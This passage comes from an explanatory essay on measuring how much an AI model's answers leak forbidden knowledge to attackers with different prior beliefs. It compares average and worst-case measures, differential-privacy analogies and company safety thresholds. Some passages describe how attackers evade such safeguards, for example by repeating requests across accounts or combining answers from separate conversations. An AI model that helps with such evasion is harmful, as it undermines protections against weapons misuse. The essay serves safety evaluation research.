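For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used language models to play the experts. Across all nine, they found no consistent tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. This is some reason not to simplify the weights by assuming that one end of the scale matters most, though the simulated experts may be unreliable. In the ransomware scenario, human experts predicted much larger increases in risk than simulated experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

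### Why decision-makers use averages

Many safety decisions involve comparing costs with benefits, which requires an estimate of expected harm. The forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* makes the general point that the priority given to treaties, laboratory safety or screening of DNA orders depends on how much of the risk comes from each source. Adding up harm across types of attacker gives this breakdown.

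Suppose 100 attackers a year ask the question from the 20-to-1 example, in the 70/20/10 mix, and that 1% of the novices, 24.5% of the half-informed attackers and 84% of the experts can act on the answer, or 14 attackers in total. For simplicity, assume each one's chance of success equals the probability that they give the correct option. The response then adds about 0.4 successful attacks a year among novices, 2.2 among half-informed attackers and 0.4 among experts, or three in total. If each successful attack does $1 million of damage, answering costs about $3 million a year in expected harm. A provider should therefore answer only if it values the answer to legitimate users at more than about $3 million a year.

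This calculation uses the gain in probability because a bit of IIL has no fixed dollar value. It also avoids the earlier problem with the order of averaging, because the average posterior minus the average prior always equals the average gain. This makes group averages from trials much easier to use.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply the same reasoning to the release of whole models. They sort cyberattackers into five tiers, from unskilled people who attack in large numbers to states, and estimate the harm that AI adds to the attacks associated with each tier. They then multiply the result by a factor for how the company releases the model, which is 1 for public access and lower for restricted access. They judge safeguards by whether they reduce access for the types of attacker responsible for most of the expected harm. A safeguard that blocks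 a large number of attackers could therefore still fail this test if those attackers would have done little harm.

### Guessed weights

One objection is that nobody knows the weights. Anterola and colleagues describe all their parameters as "author-calibrated priors", meaning they chose the values themselves for illustration. The US National Academies reviewed a 2006 government assessment of bioterrorism risk and noted that the assessment's numbers and ranking of biological agents depended on assumptions made at each of many steps. An average that can be 1.28 or 0.43 bits depending on guessed weights may look more precise than it is.

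An evaluator who tests a single attacker is still guessing the weights, because that test gives one type a weight of 100%. Rough estimates of the weights are often enough, though. Suppose a provider refuses whenever average leakage exceeds 0.5 bits, and the only attackers are novices and experts. The average passes 0.5 bits when novices make up more than about 29% of attackers, so people who think the share is 50% and people who think it is 90% can agree that the provider should refuse. Publishing the leakage for each type lets readers apply their own weights.

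Anterola and colleagues' central estimates imply that public access to a model with the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview would add roughly $67 billion of expected harm a year. That figure scales with their estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even at the low end, the added harm exceeds their $1 billion benchmark, taken from a California law on single incidents. Whether restricted access would keep the harm below that benchmark depends on which guesses are used. They found the evidence on biological risk too weak to support any number.

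### Attackers who choose and adapt

Attackers also decide whether to ask, but weighting them this way assumes they arrive at random. Experts who already know the answer may not bother to ask. If no experts and only half of the half-informed attackers in the 70/20/10 mix ask the question, the average leakage to those who ask is 1.48 bits instead of 1.28. Attackers can also respond to safeguards, for example by recruiting someone with the missing knowledge.

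The hardest attackers to count are those who would start only because the AI model exists. Murray and colleagues note that if amateurs never attempt a certain kind of attack today, the numbers of actors and attempts both start at zero, so any percentage increase leaves them at zero. The evaluator has to estimate the new numbers from scratch. Criminals also change their methods. One ransomware group known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' data is increasingly stealing it without encrypting it, so the researchers expect to have to revise and replace their risk models constantly.

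An evaluator can account for some of this in the average by estimating who would ask if the model were available, dating those estimates and revising them as attackers change. Some barriers remain even when knowledge becomes easier to get. Some of the ransomware experts argued that the main obstacle to joining a criminal network isn't technical, since one network demanded a deposit of one bitcoin and victims are more likely to take a group seriously if it has a reputation. Others thought new groups could manage without a network. An average can include only the adaptations that someone has thought of, which is one reason to calculate a worst case as well.

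### Rare attackers who could do the most harm

A simple average can also hide the attacker who could do the most damage. Suppose that out of 1,000 attackers, 999 are novices who could each do $1,000 of damage, and one is a half-informed group that could do $1 billion. The average leakage is 1.56 bits. A safeguard then stops all leakage to the novices but none to the group. The average falls to 0.0009 bits, which looks like near-total success, but the safeguard has removed at most 0.1% of the potential damage.

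The mistake here is to weight every attacker equally. If the evaluator weights each attacker by the damage they could do, the rare group gets 99.9% of the weight, and the average stays at about 0.88 bits with or without the safeguard. An average can therefore reflect a rare attacker, provided the evaluator knows that the attacker exists. But the result then depends almost entirely on what the evaluator believes about one group, and there may be little evidence about that group's prior or abilities.

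Even a correct expected value doesn't distinguish steady losses from rare catastrophes, a difference that matters to decision-makers. A guaranteed loss of $10 million a year and a 1% chance each year of losing $1 billion have the same expected cost, but most governments would treat them differently. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare catastrophes can make up much of the expected harm and that experts find them hard to estimate, and suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount.

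## Guarding against the worst-case attacker

An evaluator who doesn't trust any particular weighting of the attackers can use worst-case leakage, the largest leakage to any attacker in the set of priors. If a provider keeps that figure below a limit, leakage to each of those attackers is also below the limit, whatever the mix of novices and experts.

Glukhov and colleagues turn this idea into a formal guarantee. The provider picks a forbidden question, a set of priors, the number of questions an attacker may ask (k), and a limit in bits. The system meets the guarantee if:

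expected IIL ≤ limit, for every prior in the set and every list of k questions

"Expected" means averaged over the system's responses. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the guarantee weights each response by how often the system gives it. It therefore holds for the worst attacker and the worst questions, but not for the worst response. A system could meet a limit of 0.1 bits and still leak 2 bits one time in twenty.

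### How the set of priors decides the result

If a response settles the question, the attacker's posterior is 1, and IIL reduces to log₂(1/prior). The leakage is then 0.07 bits for the expert with a prior of 0.95, 2 bits for the novice at 0.25, and 6.6 bits for an attacker at 0.01, and it grows without limit as the prior approaches zero. The worst-case leakage of the same response can therefore be tiny or unlimited, depending on which attackers the provider includes.

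When a response doesn't settle the question, the worst-case IIL also depends on the strength of the evidence. The table gives the worst-case IIL in bits for four sets of priors, assuming that the system always gives that response and that the response favours the correct option over every wrong one to the same degree.

| Response favours the correct option | Experts only (0.95) | Novices only (0.25) | All priors from 0.01 up | All priors above zero |
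|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 1 | 0.07 | 1.56 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| 100 to 1 | 0.07 | 1.90 | 3.52 | 3.52 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.07 | 1.99 | 5.92 | 6.16 |
| Conclusively | 0.07 | 2.00 | 6.64 | No limit |

For the 20-to-1 response, the worst case is an attacker who starts near 0.10, so leaving out priors below 0.01 doesn't change the result. For a conclusive response, the lowest prior in the set determines the result, and halving that prior adds exactly one bit. A minimum prior, of the kind Clarkson and colleagues suggested, keeps the measured leakage finite, but the provider then has to justify the choice of minimum.

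Worst-case leakage depends only on the attacker in the set with the highest leakage. Adding a million experts to a set that already contains a novice would bring the average leakage close to zero but leave the worst case unchanged. Mistakes about how common each attacker is therefore don't affect the result, but one implausible prior can determine the whole policy.

### Several answers

An attacker can ask each question in a separate conversation, so the safeguard may not know what the attacker has already learned. Glukhov and colleagues prove a bound for this situation. If every single answer stays within the limit, then:

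expected IIL from k answers ≤ k × limit + dependence term

The dependence term measures how much each answer reveals about the earlier ones once the correct forbidden answer is fixed. If it is zero and the limit is 0.1 bits per answer, six answers can leak up to 0.6 bits, enough to raise a novice from 0.25 to about 0.54. To limit the total to 0.1 bits, the provider would have to keep each answer below 0.017 bits.

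The dependence term can be much larger than the rest of the bound. Suppose the answer to the forbidden question is the last digit of the safe's code, which the owner chose by adding a digit from a birthday to a digit from a phone number and keeping only the last digit of the sum. An attacker knows this rule but neither digit, and considers all ten values of each equally likely. Learning either digit alone leaks zero bits about the code, but learning both leaks 3.32 bits, all of which comes from the dependence term.

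According to Glukhov and colleagues, the term is zero if the answers are fixed, or independent of each other, once the forbidden answer is known. This could hold if the model derives all of them by a fixed rule from a single true value. The birthday and phone digits are independent at first, but not once the last digit of the code is known, because each then determines the other. The paper's attackers try to combine facts in this way, so a provider can't assume that the term is zero.

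The guarantee also assumes that the list of questions is fixed in advance, so it doesn't automatically cover attackers who adapt. In the experiments, the attacker models wrote their second round of questions after reading the answers to the first.

### The cost to legitimate users

The 2024 preprint by Glukhov and colleagues describes a simple way to meet the guarantee for single answers, adapted from a method for protecting people who answer sensitive survey questions. The system passes on the model's response with a fixed probability, and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty reply:

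share of responses passed = limit / worst-case leakage (or 1, if the worst case is below the limit)

The choice is random so that attackers learn nothing from an empty reply. If a filter blocked only the most useful responses, attackers would know from an empty reply that they were getting close.

For example, we can treat the IIL figures from the 20-to-1 example as expected leakages and set a limit of 0.1 bits. If the set contains every prior, the worst case is 1.92 bits and the system passes about 5% of responses. If the provider assumes that only experts will ask, the worst case is 0.07 bits and the system passes every response. If the responses were conclusive, the system would pass 1.5% of them with a minimum prior of 0.01 and none without a minimum.

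Legitimate users lose value in the same proportion if empty replies are worthless to them, so a 5% pass rate leaves them with 5% of the value they would otherwise have had. The formula also sets a single pass rate for all questions under the rule, based on the most revealing question anyone could ask. At a 5% pass rate, a provider that applied the rule to every question would block 95% of its answers to requests for recipes and homework help.

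Despite this drawback, the rule gives less protection than the limit suggests. Each request returns either nothing or the full response, and a user who asked 13 times would have about an even chance of receiving the full response at least once. This is consistent with the bound for several answers, which allows 1.3 bits over 13 attempts. The rule therefore works only if the provider can limit the number of attempts, including those made from several accounts.

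Other ways of meeting the guarantee may be less wasteful, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that all of them face a ceiling. A legitimate user's expected gain in information can't exceed the limit plus the smallest value, over all forbidden questions and all priors in the set, of the following sum:

what the user wants to know beyond the forbidden question + what the attacker learns about permissible answers

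Adding an attacker to the set can lower this ceiling but never raise it. If the sum is 1.5 bits for one attacker and 0.4 bits for another, and the limit is 0.1 bits, the ceiling is 1.6 bits with only the first attacker in the set and 0.5 bits with both. The ceiling matters most for people whose questions overlap with an attacker's, such as a toxicologist who needs the same fact as a poisoner. But a lower ceiling doesn't prove that anyone loses information, because a user's actual gain may already have been below it.

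### Measures that need no prior

Some measures of leakage have a worst case that an evaluator can calculate without choosing a set of priors. Quantitative information flow often measures the factor by which a system's output multiplies an attacker's chance of guessing a secret in one try. The largest value of this factor over all priors, expressed in bits, is the system's min-capacity, also known as its Bayes capacity:

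min-capacity = log₂(sum, over all responses, of the highest probability that any answer gives to that response)

To apply this to the 20-to-1 example, we also need to know what else the system might have said. Suppose it has four possible responses, each favouring a different option. It gives the one favouring the correct option with probability 20/23 and each of the others with probability 1/23. Each response's highest probability is 20/23, which occurs when the option it favours is correct. These four maximums add up to 3.48, and the base-2 logarithm of that sum is 1.80 bits.

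*An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (Zarrabian and Sadeghi, 2024) explains that the uniform prior reaches this maximum. In the example, the novice has the uniform prior, and their chance of guessing correctly rises from 0.25 to 0.87, a factor of 3.48. The theorem also covers attackers with other goals. For any non-negative gain function, the response can't multiply an attacker's expected gain by more than 3.48.

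Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, arrived at the same formula from a different starting point. They assume the attacker wants to guess something connected to the secret, but the system's designer doesn't know what. Their "maximal leakage" is the largest factor by which the output can multiply the chance of guessing any such thing. The attacker's prior affects it only by determining which answers the attacker considers possible. The result doesn't change if the attacker gets several guesses, only needs to come close, or decides what to guess after seeing the output. The paper argues for making as few assumptions about attackers as possible, because a guarantee is void if any of its assumptions is false.

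This generality helps when the designer has overlooked something. In *Compositional security and collateral leakage*, Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues (2016) describe a user who must replace a password with a different one. There are only three possible passwords, and someone looking over the user's shoulder learns one that isn't the new one. If the user still has the old password on another account, the observer's chance of guessing it rises from 1/3 to 1/2, even though the login program has nothing to do with that account. A bound on the leakage of every connected secret covers this case even if the designer didn't think of it. By contrast, the guarantee by Glukhov and colleagues covers only the forbidden questions on the provider's list.

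### Why min-capacity doesn't limit IIL

The min-capacity theorem doesn't hold for IIL. The table compares the two measures for the 20-to-1 example and adds an attacker who assigns probability 0.10 to the correct option and 0.30 to each wrong option.

| Attacker | Prior on the correct option | One-guess leakage (bits) | IIL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently wrong | 0.02 | 0 | 1.12 |
| Mildly misled | 0.10 | 1.54 | 1.92 |
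| Novice | 0.25 | 1.80 | 1.56 |
| Half-informed | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Expert | 0.95 | 0 | 0.07 |

One-guess leakage is highest for the novice, at 1.80 bits, but IIL peaks at 1.92 bits, near a prior of 0.10. The gap between the two measures is much larger for a conclusive response. The min-capacity is 2 bits because there are four options, but the IIL for an attacker with a prior of 0.01 is 6.64 bits.

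The measures differ because one-guess leakage averages over the possible responses using the attacker's own probabilities. No single response would persuade the confidently wrong attacker to change their guess, so by this measure they gain nothing. IIL uses the answer the evaluator knows to be correct, and the attacker's belief in that answer rose from 0.02 to 0.29. A provider worried about misinformed attackers therefore can't rely on min-capacity.

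A stricter measure does limit IIL. It is the largest ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities that different answers give to the same response. Zarrabian and Sadeghi identify this ratio as the quantity limited by local differential privacy, a standard used when people randomize their own data before sharing it. In the example, the ratio is 20, or 4.32 bits. No attacker's belief in any option can grow by more than a factor of 20, so IIL can't exceed 4.32 bits for any prior. This limit is loose, since the true maximum is 1.92 bits.

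These formulas all require the probability of every response under every possible answer. That is manageable for a password checker, but a language model can produce an enormous number of responses. Issa and colleagues show that estimating maximal leakage from samples takes more data as the number of outputs grows, and that it's feasible only if the evaluator knows a lower limit on the probability of each possible secret. Forbidden facts are also harder to test than passwords, because a tester can give a password checker a different password but can't observe how a model would have responded if a different scientific fact were true.

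### Attackers who know almost everything

Privacy researchers have long tried to protect data without knowing what an attacker already knows. *Worst-Case Background Knowledge for Privacy-Preserving Data Publishing* (Martin, Kifer and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a hospital that publishes its patients' diseases in groups. Ed's group contains five men, of whom two have flu, two have lung cancer and one has mumps. A neighbour who knows only that Ed is in this group gives him a 2 in 5 chance of having lung cancer. If she also knows that he had mumps as a child and is very unlikely to get it again, the chance rises to 1 in 2. If she then finds out that he doesn't have flu, she knows he has lung cancer.

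Martin and colleagues measure how much the published table could reveal to a neighbour who knows any k facts, where a fact is a simple if-then statement about the patients. This way, they don't have to guess which facts the neighbour knows. They need some limit on k, because someone who knew the disease of every patient but one could work out the last from any table of this kind. More cautious publishers can choose a larger k.

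In the safe example, the worst-case IIL can be very sensitive to k. The note on the desk gives the last digit of the code. The worst-case IIL is 0.003 bits if attackers know none of the other three digits, and 0.03, 0.33 or 3.32 bits if they may know one, two or three. Each additional known digit multiplies it by ten. A provider that assumed attackers knew at most two digits would therefore underestimate the leakage to the former employee by a factor of ten.

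An evaluator may find k easier to discuss with subject experts than probabilities, since experts can say which papers or techniques an attacker might know. But k depends on what counts as one fact. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that some properties of a table take a very large number of their if-then statements to express, so a small k could exclude an attacker with ordinary knowledge.

Differential privacy goes further and protects each person even from someone who knows everyone else's data. It adds randomness to a system's outputs so that changing one person's record has little effect on the probability of any output:

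probability of an output with the record ≤ e^ε × probability of that output without it

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, prove that this is equivalent to limiting how far an attacker's beliefs can move. For every prior, the attacker's posterior that a person is in the data must be between e^−ε and e^ε times the prior. In one of their examples, a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that an employee gave a negative answer in a survey. If the published totals satisfy this definition with ε = 0.1, the manager's belief must stay between 48% and 52%.

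This guarantee requires few assumptions about attackers, but it does require some about the data. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* that the standard guarantee fails when people's records are correlated, because one person's information can then affect the output through other people's records.

Differential privacy also permits the release of general facts, and the answers that misuse safeguards are meant to block are usually general facts. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that differential privacy compares what an attacker learns from a release with what they would have learned if one person's information had been removed first. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, readers learn that a particular smoker is at risk whether or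 not that smoker took part, so this doesn't count as a breach. Similarly, a model trained so that no single document has much influence on it could still state a dangerous fact that appears in thousands of documents.

A provider could instead apply the same kind of limit to the forbidden answer itself. The system's responses would then have to be almost equally probable whichever answer was correct. That would protect against an attacker with any prior, but it would make the responses almost useless to anyone with a legitimate reason to ask.

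### When assumptions about attackers fail

The best argument for guarding against the worst case is that attackers may learn more after the provider has answered, when the answer can't be taken back. Steinke and Ullman (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy*, give the example of an employer who learns that two employees have expensive medical conditions. That number alone doesn't identify anyone, but if the employer later finds out that it was one before you were hired, your condition is no longer private.

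The same can happen with misuse leakage. The response that counts 20 to 1 against two wrong options, but fits the third as well as the correct one, leaks 0.44 bits to a novice with a uniform prior. Suppose a paper published a year later rules out the third wrong option. The paper alone would raise the novice's probability for the correct option to 0.33. A novice who also saved the old response reaches 0.91, so the response now leaks 1.32 bits, three times as much as when the provider gave it. The provider would have seen the larger figure from the start if its original set of priors had included one that already ruled out the third option.

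Steinke and Ullman also distinguish between assumptions about nature and assumptions about attackers. A statistician who assumes that data follow a bell curve will usually get a reasonable estimate even if the curve is slightly wrong, because nobody is trying to exploit the mistake. An attacker may deliberately exploit a wrong assumption. In one of their examples, an attacker who already knows some facts about one person uses them to design a query that reveals that person's secret, even though the assumptions about the data are exactly right.

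Blanc, Pires and Pitassi (2025), in *Differential privacy from axioms*, asked whether a weaker definition that protects only typical datasets could make private analysis much easier. They proved that any privacy measure satisfying four axioms is equivalent to differential privacy, as long as the analyst can collect more data (roughly the square of the original amount, in the best known case). This suggests that giving up worst-case protection helps statistical analysis less than one might expect.

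The result probably doesn't apply to misuse leakage. One axiom requires the total privacy loss to grow more slowly than the number of analyses, whereas the bound by Glukhov and colleagues grows in proportion to the number of answers. Another requires that more data can improve privacy, because each person's data then has less influence, but more data doesn't similarly reduce the leakage of a forbidden fact.

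### Worst cases that may describe nobody

The worst-case attacker may not exist. *Statistical Privacy* (2025) describes an attacker who knows almost the entire database as an extreme case that rarely occurs in practice. Protecting against one can add unnecessary noise. *Differential privacy with partial knowledge* (2019) considers a referendum in which an attacker is uncertain about only 1% of the votes, or 100,000 votes. That uncertainty can be enough to stop the attacker from working out how one person voted, even though the official result contains no noise.

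Researchers sometimes assume an extreme attacker because it simplifies the mathematics. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026), which studies a common method of private training, notes that analyses usually give the attacker knowledge that isn't realistically available for this reason. This is a legitimate way to prove an upper limit, but it doesn't show that such attackers exist. More realistic assumptions make the mathematics harder, although *Parallel Composition for Statistical Privacy* (2026) derives bounds over several queries for attackers with limited knowledge.

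Which type of attacker is the worst case also depends on the leakage measure, so an evaluator has to choose the measure first. Kazan and colleagues show that when leakage is measured by the gain in probability, the worst prior is 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)). For evidence of 20 to 1, that gives a prior of 0.18 and a gain of 0.63. For the same response, the worst case is an attacker at 0.10 under IIL, the novice at 0.25 under one-guess leakage, and whoever has the lowest prior in the set under the plain log ratio.

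Privacy practice suggests that worst-case limits are hard to stick to. *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports that ε should be 1 or less in theory, but that organisations commonly use 10 or more. At 10, a worst-case attacker could learn a private yes-or-no fact with 99.995% accuracy. The usual defence of such high values is that realistic attackers would be much less accurate, but this brings back the assumptions about attackers that the worst-case approach was meant to remove.

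That defence may well be right, since Swanberg and colleagues note that systems with an ε between 100 and a billion have withstood the best known attempts to reconstruct training data, although better attacks could still appear. They propose combining the guarantee with the attacker's prior chance of success. With ε = 1, an attacker who starts with a 50% chance of guessing whether someone is in the data can raise it to at most 73%, and one who starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing a secret can raise it to at most about 2.7 in 1,000. The guarantee holds for every prior, but an evaluator still needs to assume one to calculate the risk.

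A more moderate approach is to report typical leakage alongside the worst case, since the two can be far apart, as *Information-theoretic metrics for Local Differential Privacy protocols* argues (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Škorić and Li, 2019). Steinke and Ullman suggest instead keeping the worst case for privacy and using assumptions about typical data only to estimate how useful the results will be. For a language model, this would mean limiting how much leaks to any attacker in the set, then choosing the safeguard that least reduces the model's usefulness to typical legitimate users. A wrong assumption about those users would make the model less useful but not less safe.

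Even a realistic worst case can focus on the wrong attacker, because the one who learns most isn't always the one who can do most harm. In the 20-to-1 example, the confidence of the attacker with the highest IIL rises from 0.10 to 0.69. If attackers act only at 90% confidence, this attacker does nothing, while the half-informed attacker acts after gaining only 0.89 bits. A provider that considered only half-informed attackers and experts could set a limit of 0.9 bits, allow the response every time and meet the guarantee, while still giving the half-informed attacker enough confidence to act.

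The provider could instead limit the largest increase in expected harm from any attacker in the set. That would prioritize the half-informed attacker, but it would require estimates of each attacker's resources, chance of success and potential damage. Those estimates are as uncertain as the weights in an average, although the provider would no longer have to guess how many attackers of each type there are.

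## How a chosen prior can be justified

An average and a worst case are both calculated over a list of attackers, whose priors the evaluator must choose. This choice can greatly change the measured leakage. The 20-to-1 response leaks 0.07 bits to an attacker with a prior of 0.95 and 1.92 bits to one with a prior of 0.10. An evaluator can defend a prior by measuring it, treating all answers as equally likely, asking experts, or adopting the attacker specified in a safety policy.

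### Measuring what people believe

The most direct way to justify a prior is to ask people who resemble the attacker how probable each answer is, before they see any response. Researchers can pay them in a way that rewards honesty. One common rule penalizes each stated probability by the square of its distance from the truth, which counts as 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and pays more for smaller penalties. Someone who believes an answer has a probability of 0.25 expects a penalty of about 0.19 if they report 0.25, but 0.25 if they report 0 or 0.50.

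People can report their probabilities honestly and still be badly calibrated. They are well calibrated if about 70% of the answers they call 70% likely are correct, and likewise for other figures. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices without models who said they were 100% confident were right only about 35% of the time. The 20-to-1 response leaks nothing to these people if the evaluator uses their stated certainty as the prior, but it leaks 1.27 bits if the evaluator uses 0.35 instead.

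The corrected figure describes what the group knows, but perhaps nobody in the group holds that belief. About a third of these answers came from people who were sure of the truth, and the rest from people who were sure of something false. IIL depends on what an attacker believes, so it seems better to start from the stated beliefs and treat poor calibration as a warning. Few people who say "100%" would ignore strong evidence. Researchers could measure how much such people change their beliefs by giving them good answers to harmless questions.

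Asking participants for a prior can also change the result. Someone who has just written down 0.30 may stay close to it to be consistent, which would make the response look less useful than it was. Researchers can check for this by asking half the participants for an estimate both before and after the response, and the other half only after it. If the second group ends up more confident, being asked early probably lowered the first group's final estimates.

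Very small priors are harder to justify. Most people can't tell a belief of 0.01 from one of 0.001, yet the 20-to-1 response leaks 0.68 bits at the first and 0.08 bits at the second. Counting correct answers doesn't help much, because if one person in 100 knows the answer, a sample of 50 will probably include nobody who does.

Estimating even a moderate prior takes more participants than most trials have had. Suppose ten novices assign the correct option an average probability of 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 0.11 to 0.39, and the leakage to an attacker whose prior falls in that interval could be anywhere from 1.2 to 1.9 bits.

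### Who is representative

Real attackers don't volunteer for studies, so researchers recruit people who only partly resemble them. A paid student, for example, stops when the session ends, while an attacker may spend months on the problem. Attackers also choose their own questions, and someone who asks a model about an obscure procedure has probably read about it first. They may therefore know more about it than a random student, or hold a mistaken belief that the student doesn't.

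In the trials, "novice" has covered people with quite different backgrounds, from students who had taken a university biology course to people who had never worked in a biology laboratory. A prior based on one of these groups needs to be checked before it is applied to another.

Experts are sometimes asked to prompt a model as a novice would. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of such a test on GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's flagship model of November 2026. OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to use a version without safeguards. They had to write minimal, open-ended prompts, like an attacker without specialised knowledge who is looking for ideas. The experts concluded that the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats.

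Experts can imitate a novice's prompts, but they still read the responses with an expert's knowledge. They might recognise a valuable hint that a novice would miss, or dismiss a familiar fact that a novice would find very helpful. The exercise is a reasonable test of what information the model gives in response to vague prompts, but it doesn't measure a novice's beliefs before or after the response.

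OpenAI had good reason to use so few people, because the findings might themselves be dangerous, and it kept the details within the testing group. The same concern rules out giving 100 students a forbidden question and a helpful answer, so studies of ordinary people must use harmless questions of similar difficulty. The evaluator then has to argue that people's priors on the substitute questions resemble their priors on the real ones. Using a language model in place of the attacker avoids the security problem, but the test then measures only the model's own priors.

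Measuring participants' knowledge is still the best available way to justify a novice attacker's prior on questions where a good substitute exists. Its weakness is that the participants may not know the same things as the attacker, and a larger sample of unrepresentative people doesn't fix that.

### Treating every answer as equally likely

An evaluator who has no information about the attacker can give every answer the same probability, which philosophers call the principle of indifference. This gives 0.25 to each option on a four-option question and 0.10 on a ten-option question, so the prior depends on how many wrong answers the question's author wrote.

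The table applies the principle to questions with different numbers of options. The middle columns are for a response that favours the correct option 20 to 1 over each of the others, and the last column is for one that leaves no doubt about which option is correct.

| Number of options | Prior | Posterior after 20-to-1 response | IIL (bits) | IIL if the response is conclusive (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
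| 2 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 1.56 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 1.92 | 3.32 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 6.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 9.97 |

Adding six wrong options to a four-option question raises the leakage of the 20-to-1 response from 1.56 to 1.92 bits, even though the attacker knows no less than before. Adding another 990 reduces that leakage to almost zero, but the leakage of a conclusive response keeps growing as options are added. An evaluator who compares two models on tests with different numbers of options could therefore mistake a difference between the tests for a difference between the models.

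An open-ended question has no list of options to divide the probability among. If the evaluator allows infinitely many possible answers, a uniform prior would have to give each one a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule can't raise. If the evaluator writes a finite list, its length determines each answer's prior probability and therefore the result.

Quantities cause a related difficulty, because people can describe the same quantity in several ways. Suppose an attacker knows only that a cubic container has sides of up to 2 metres, and wants to know whether they are shorter than 1 metre. The probability that they are is 0.50 if every length is equally likely, but 1 in 8 if every volume up to 8 cubic metres is equally likely. The attacker has no reason to prefer either assumption, yet the choice changes the measured leakage. If the sides are in fact shorter than 1 metre and a response favours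 that answer 20 to 1, it leaks 0.89 bits under the first assumption and 1.90 bits under the second.

Printed options also reveal information. Suppose a novice can think of 1,000 equally plausible answers to an open question. Reading four options, one of which must be right, raises the novice's belief in the correct answer from 0.001 to 0.25. This is an IIL of 1.99 bits, more than the 1.56 bits that the 20-to-1 response then adds. An attacker outside the test has no such list. The novice may also rule out an option that looks absurd, which raises the prior to 0.33 and reduces the response's leakage from 1.56 bits to 1.32.

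Researchers can reduce this problem by asking people to write down their own candidate answers, with probabilities, before showing them any options. Some people will leave out the correct answer, so the evaluator needs a rule for how much probability to assign to "something I haven't thought of". That rule will affect the result.

A uniform prior is a useful reference point on a fixed multiple-choice test because two evaluators with the same test get the same number, and neither can adjust it to suit an employer. But there is little evidence that it describes attackers. Even the small attacker model in the biology example from the founding experiments started with 84% of its probability on a wrong option.

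### Asking experts about attackers

Experts can use evidence that can't be collected with a questionnaire, such as court records, seized documents or years of experience investigating a particular kind of crime. Murray and colleagues found that their cybersecurity experts disagreed less about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers. This is mildly encouraging because a prior is a probability, but the experts were estimating chances of success rather than beliefs about answers.

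However, experts in a subject may be poor judges of what beginners know. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices without models completed the core tasks only about a third as often as the researchers had planned for, yet more than half of them grew cells, which was supposed to require a mentor. The researchers had designed the tasks and still misjudged novices in both directions, so an expert's guess that a typical attacker starts at 0.25 needs a wide margin of error.

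An evaluator can test experts before relying on their estimates of what attackers know. For example, the evaluator can ask them to predict how many students will answer each of 20 harmless questions correctly, then give the students the questions. The evaluator then gives more weight to the experts whose predictions were close when estimating answers to the questions that nobody can test. Predicting students' scores well doesn't prove that an expert understands attackers, but the test would at least identify experts who overestimate what people outside their field know.

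The evaluator also has to decide how to combine estimates that differ. Suppose three experts put the novice's prior at 0.05, 0.25 and 0.60. The 20-to-1 response leaks 1.72, 1.56 and 0.67 bits at those priors. Reporting only the average, 1.32 bits, would hide that spread. It helps to collect the estimates before the experts talk to each other and to ask for the reasons behind each one. One expert may be picturing a schoolchild and another a graduate in a neighbouring field, in which case their estimates are about different people and don't conflict.

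### Attackers that safety policies name

A provider can also define its attacker as whoever its own safety policy is meant to stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for biological and chemical capability. A model reaches High if, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets them create known threats. A novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". A model reaches Critical if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if, with the right tools and equipment, it can complete the engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

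Anthropic makes a similar division in its *Risk Report* (February 2026). Its threat model for known weapons concerns "individuals or small groups with limited resources". Its threat model for novel weapons concerns "moderately resourced threat actors", such as teams with expert backing, and damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The capability threshold for known weapons is CB-1, which covers significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, and the threshold for novel weapons is CB-2. Amazon's February 2025 framework names only non-experts.

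| Threshold | Attacker | Weapon | What the attacker already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Novice with basic relevant training | Known | The general science, but few specialised answers |
| OpenAI Critical | Expert, or no human | Novel | The existing field, but not necessarily the new step |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Individual or small group with basic technical training | Known | Much the same as for High |
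| Anthropic CB-2 | Moderately resourced team, possibly with experts | Novel | As much as the team's best-informed member |
| Amazon | Non-expert | Weapons of mass destruction | Little beyond public research and tools |

No company gives a probability, so the last column is an interpretation. No single probability could cover every question, because a person with a basic technical background might start at 0.95 on one question and 0.02 on the next. A policy can justify studying novices, but the evaluator still has to find out what novices believe about each question.

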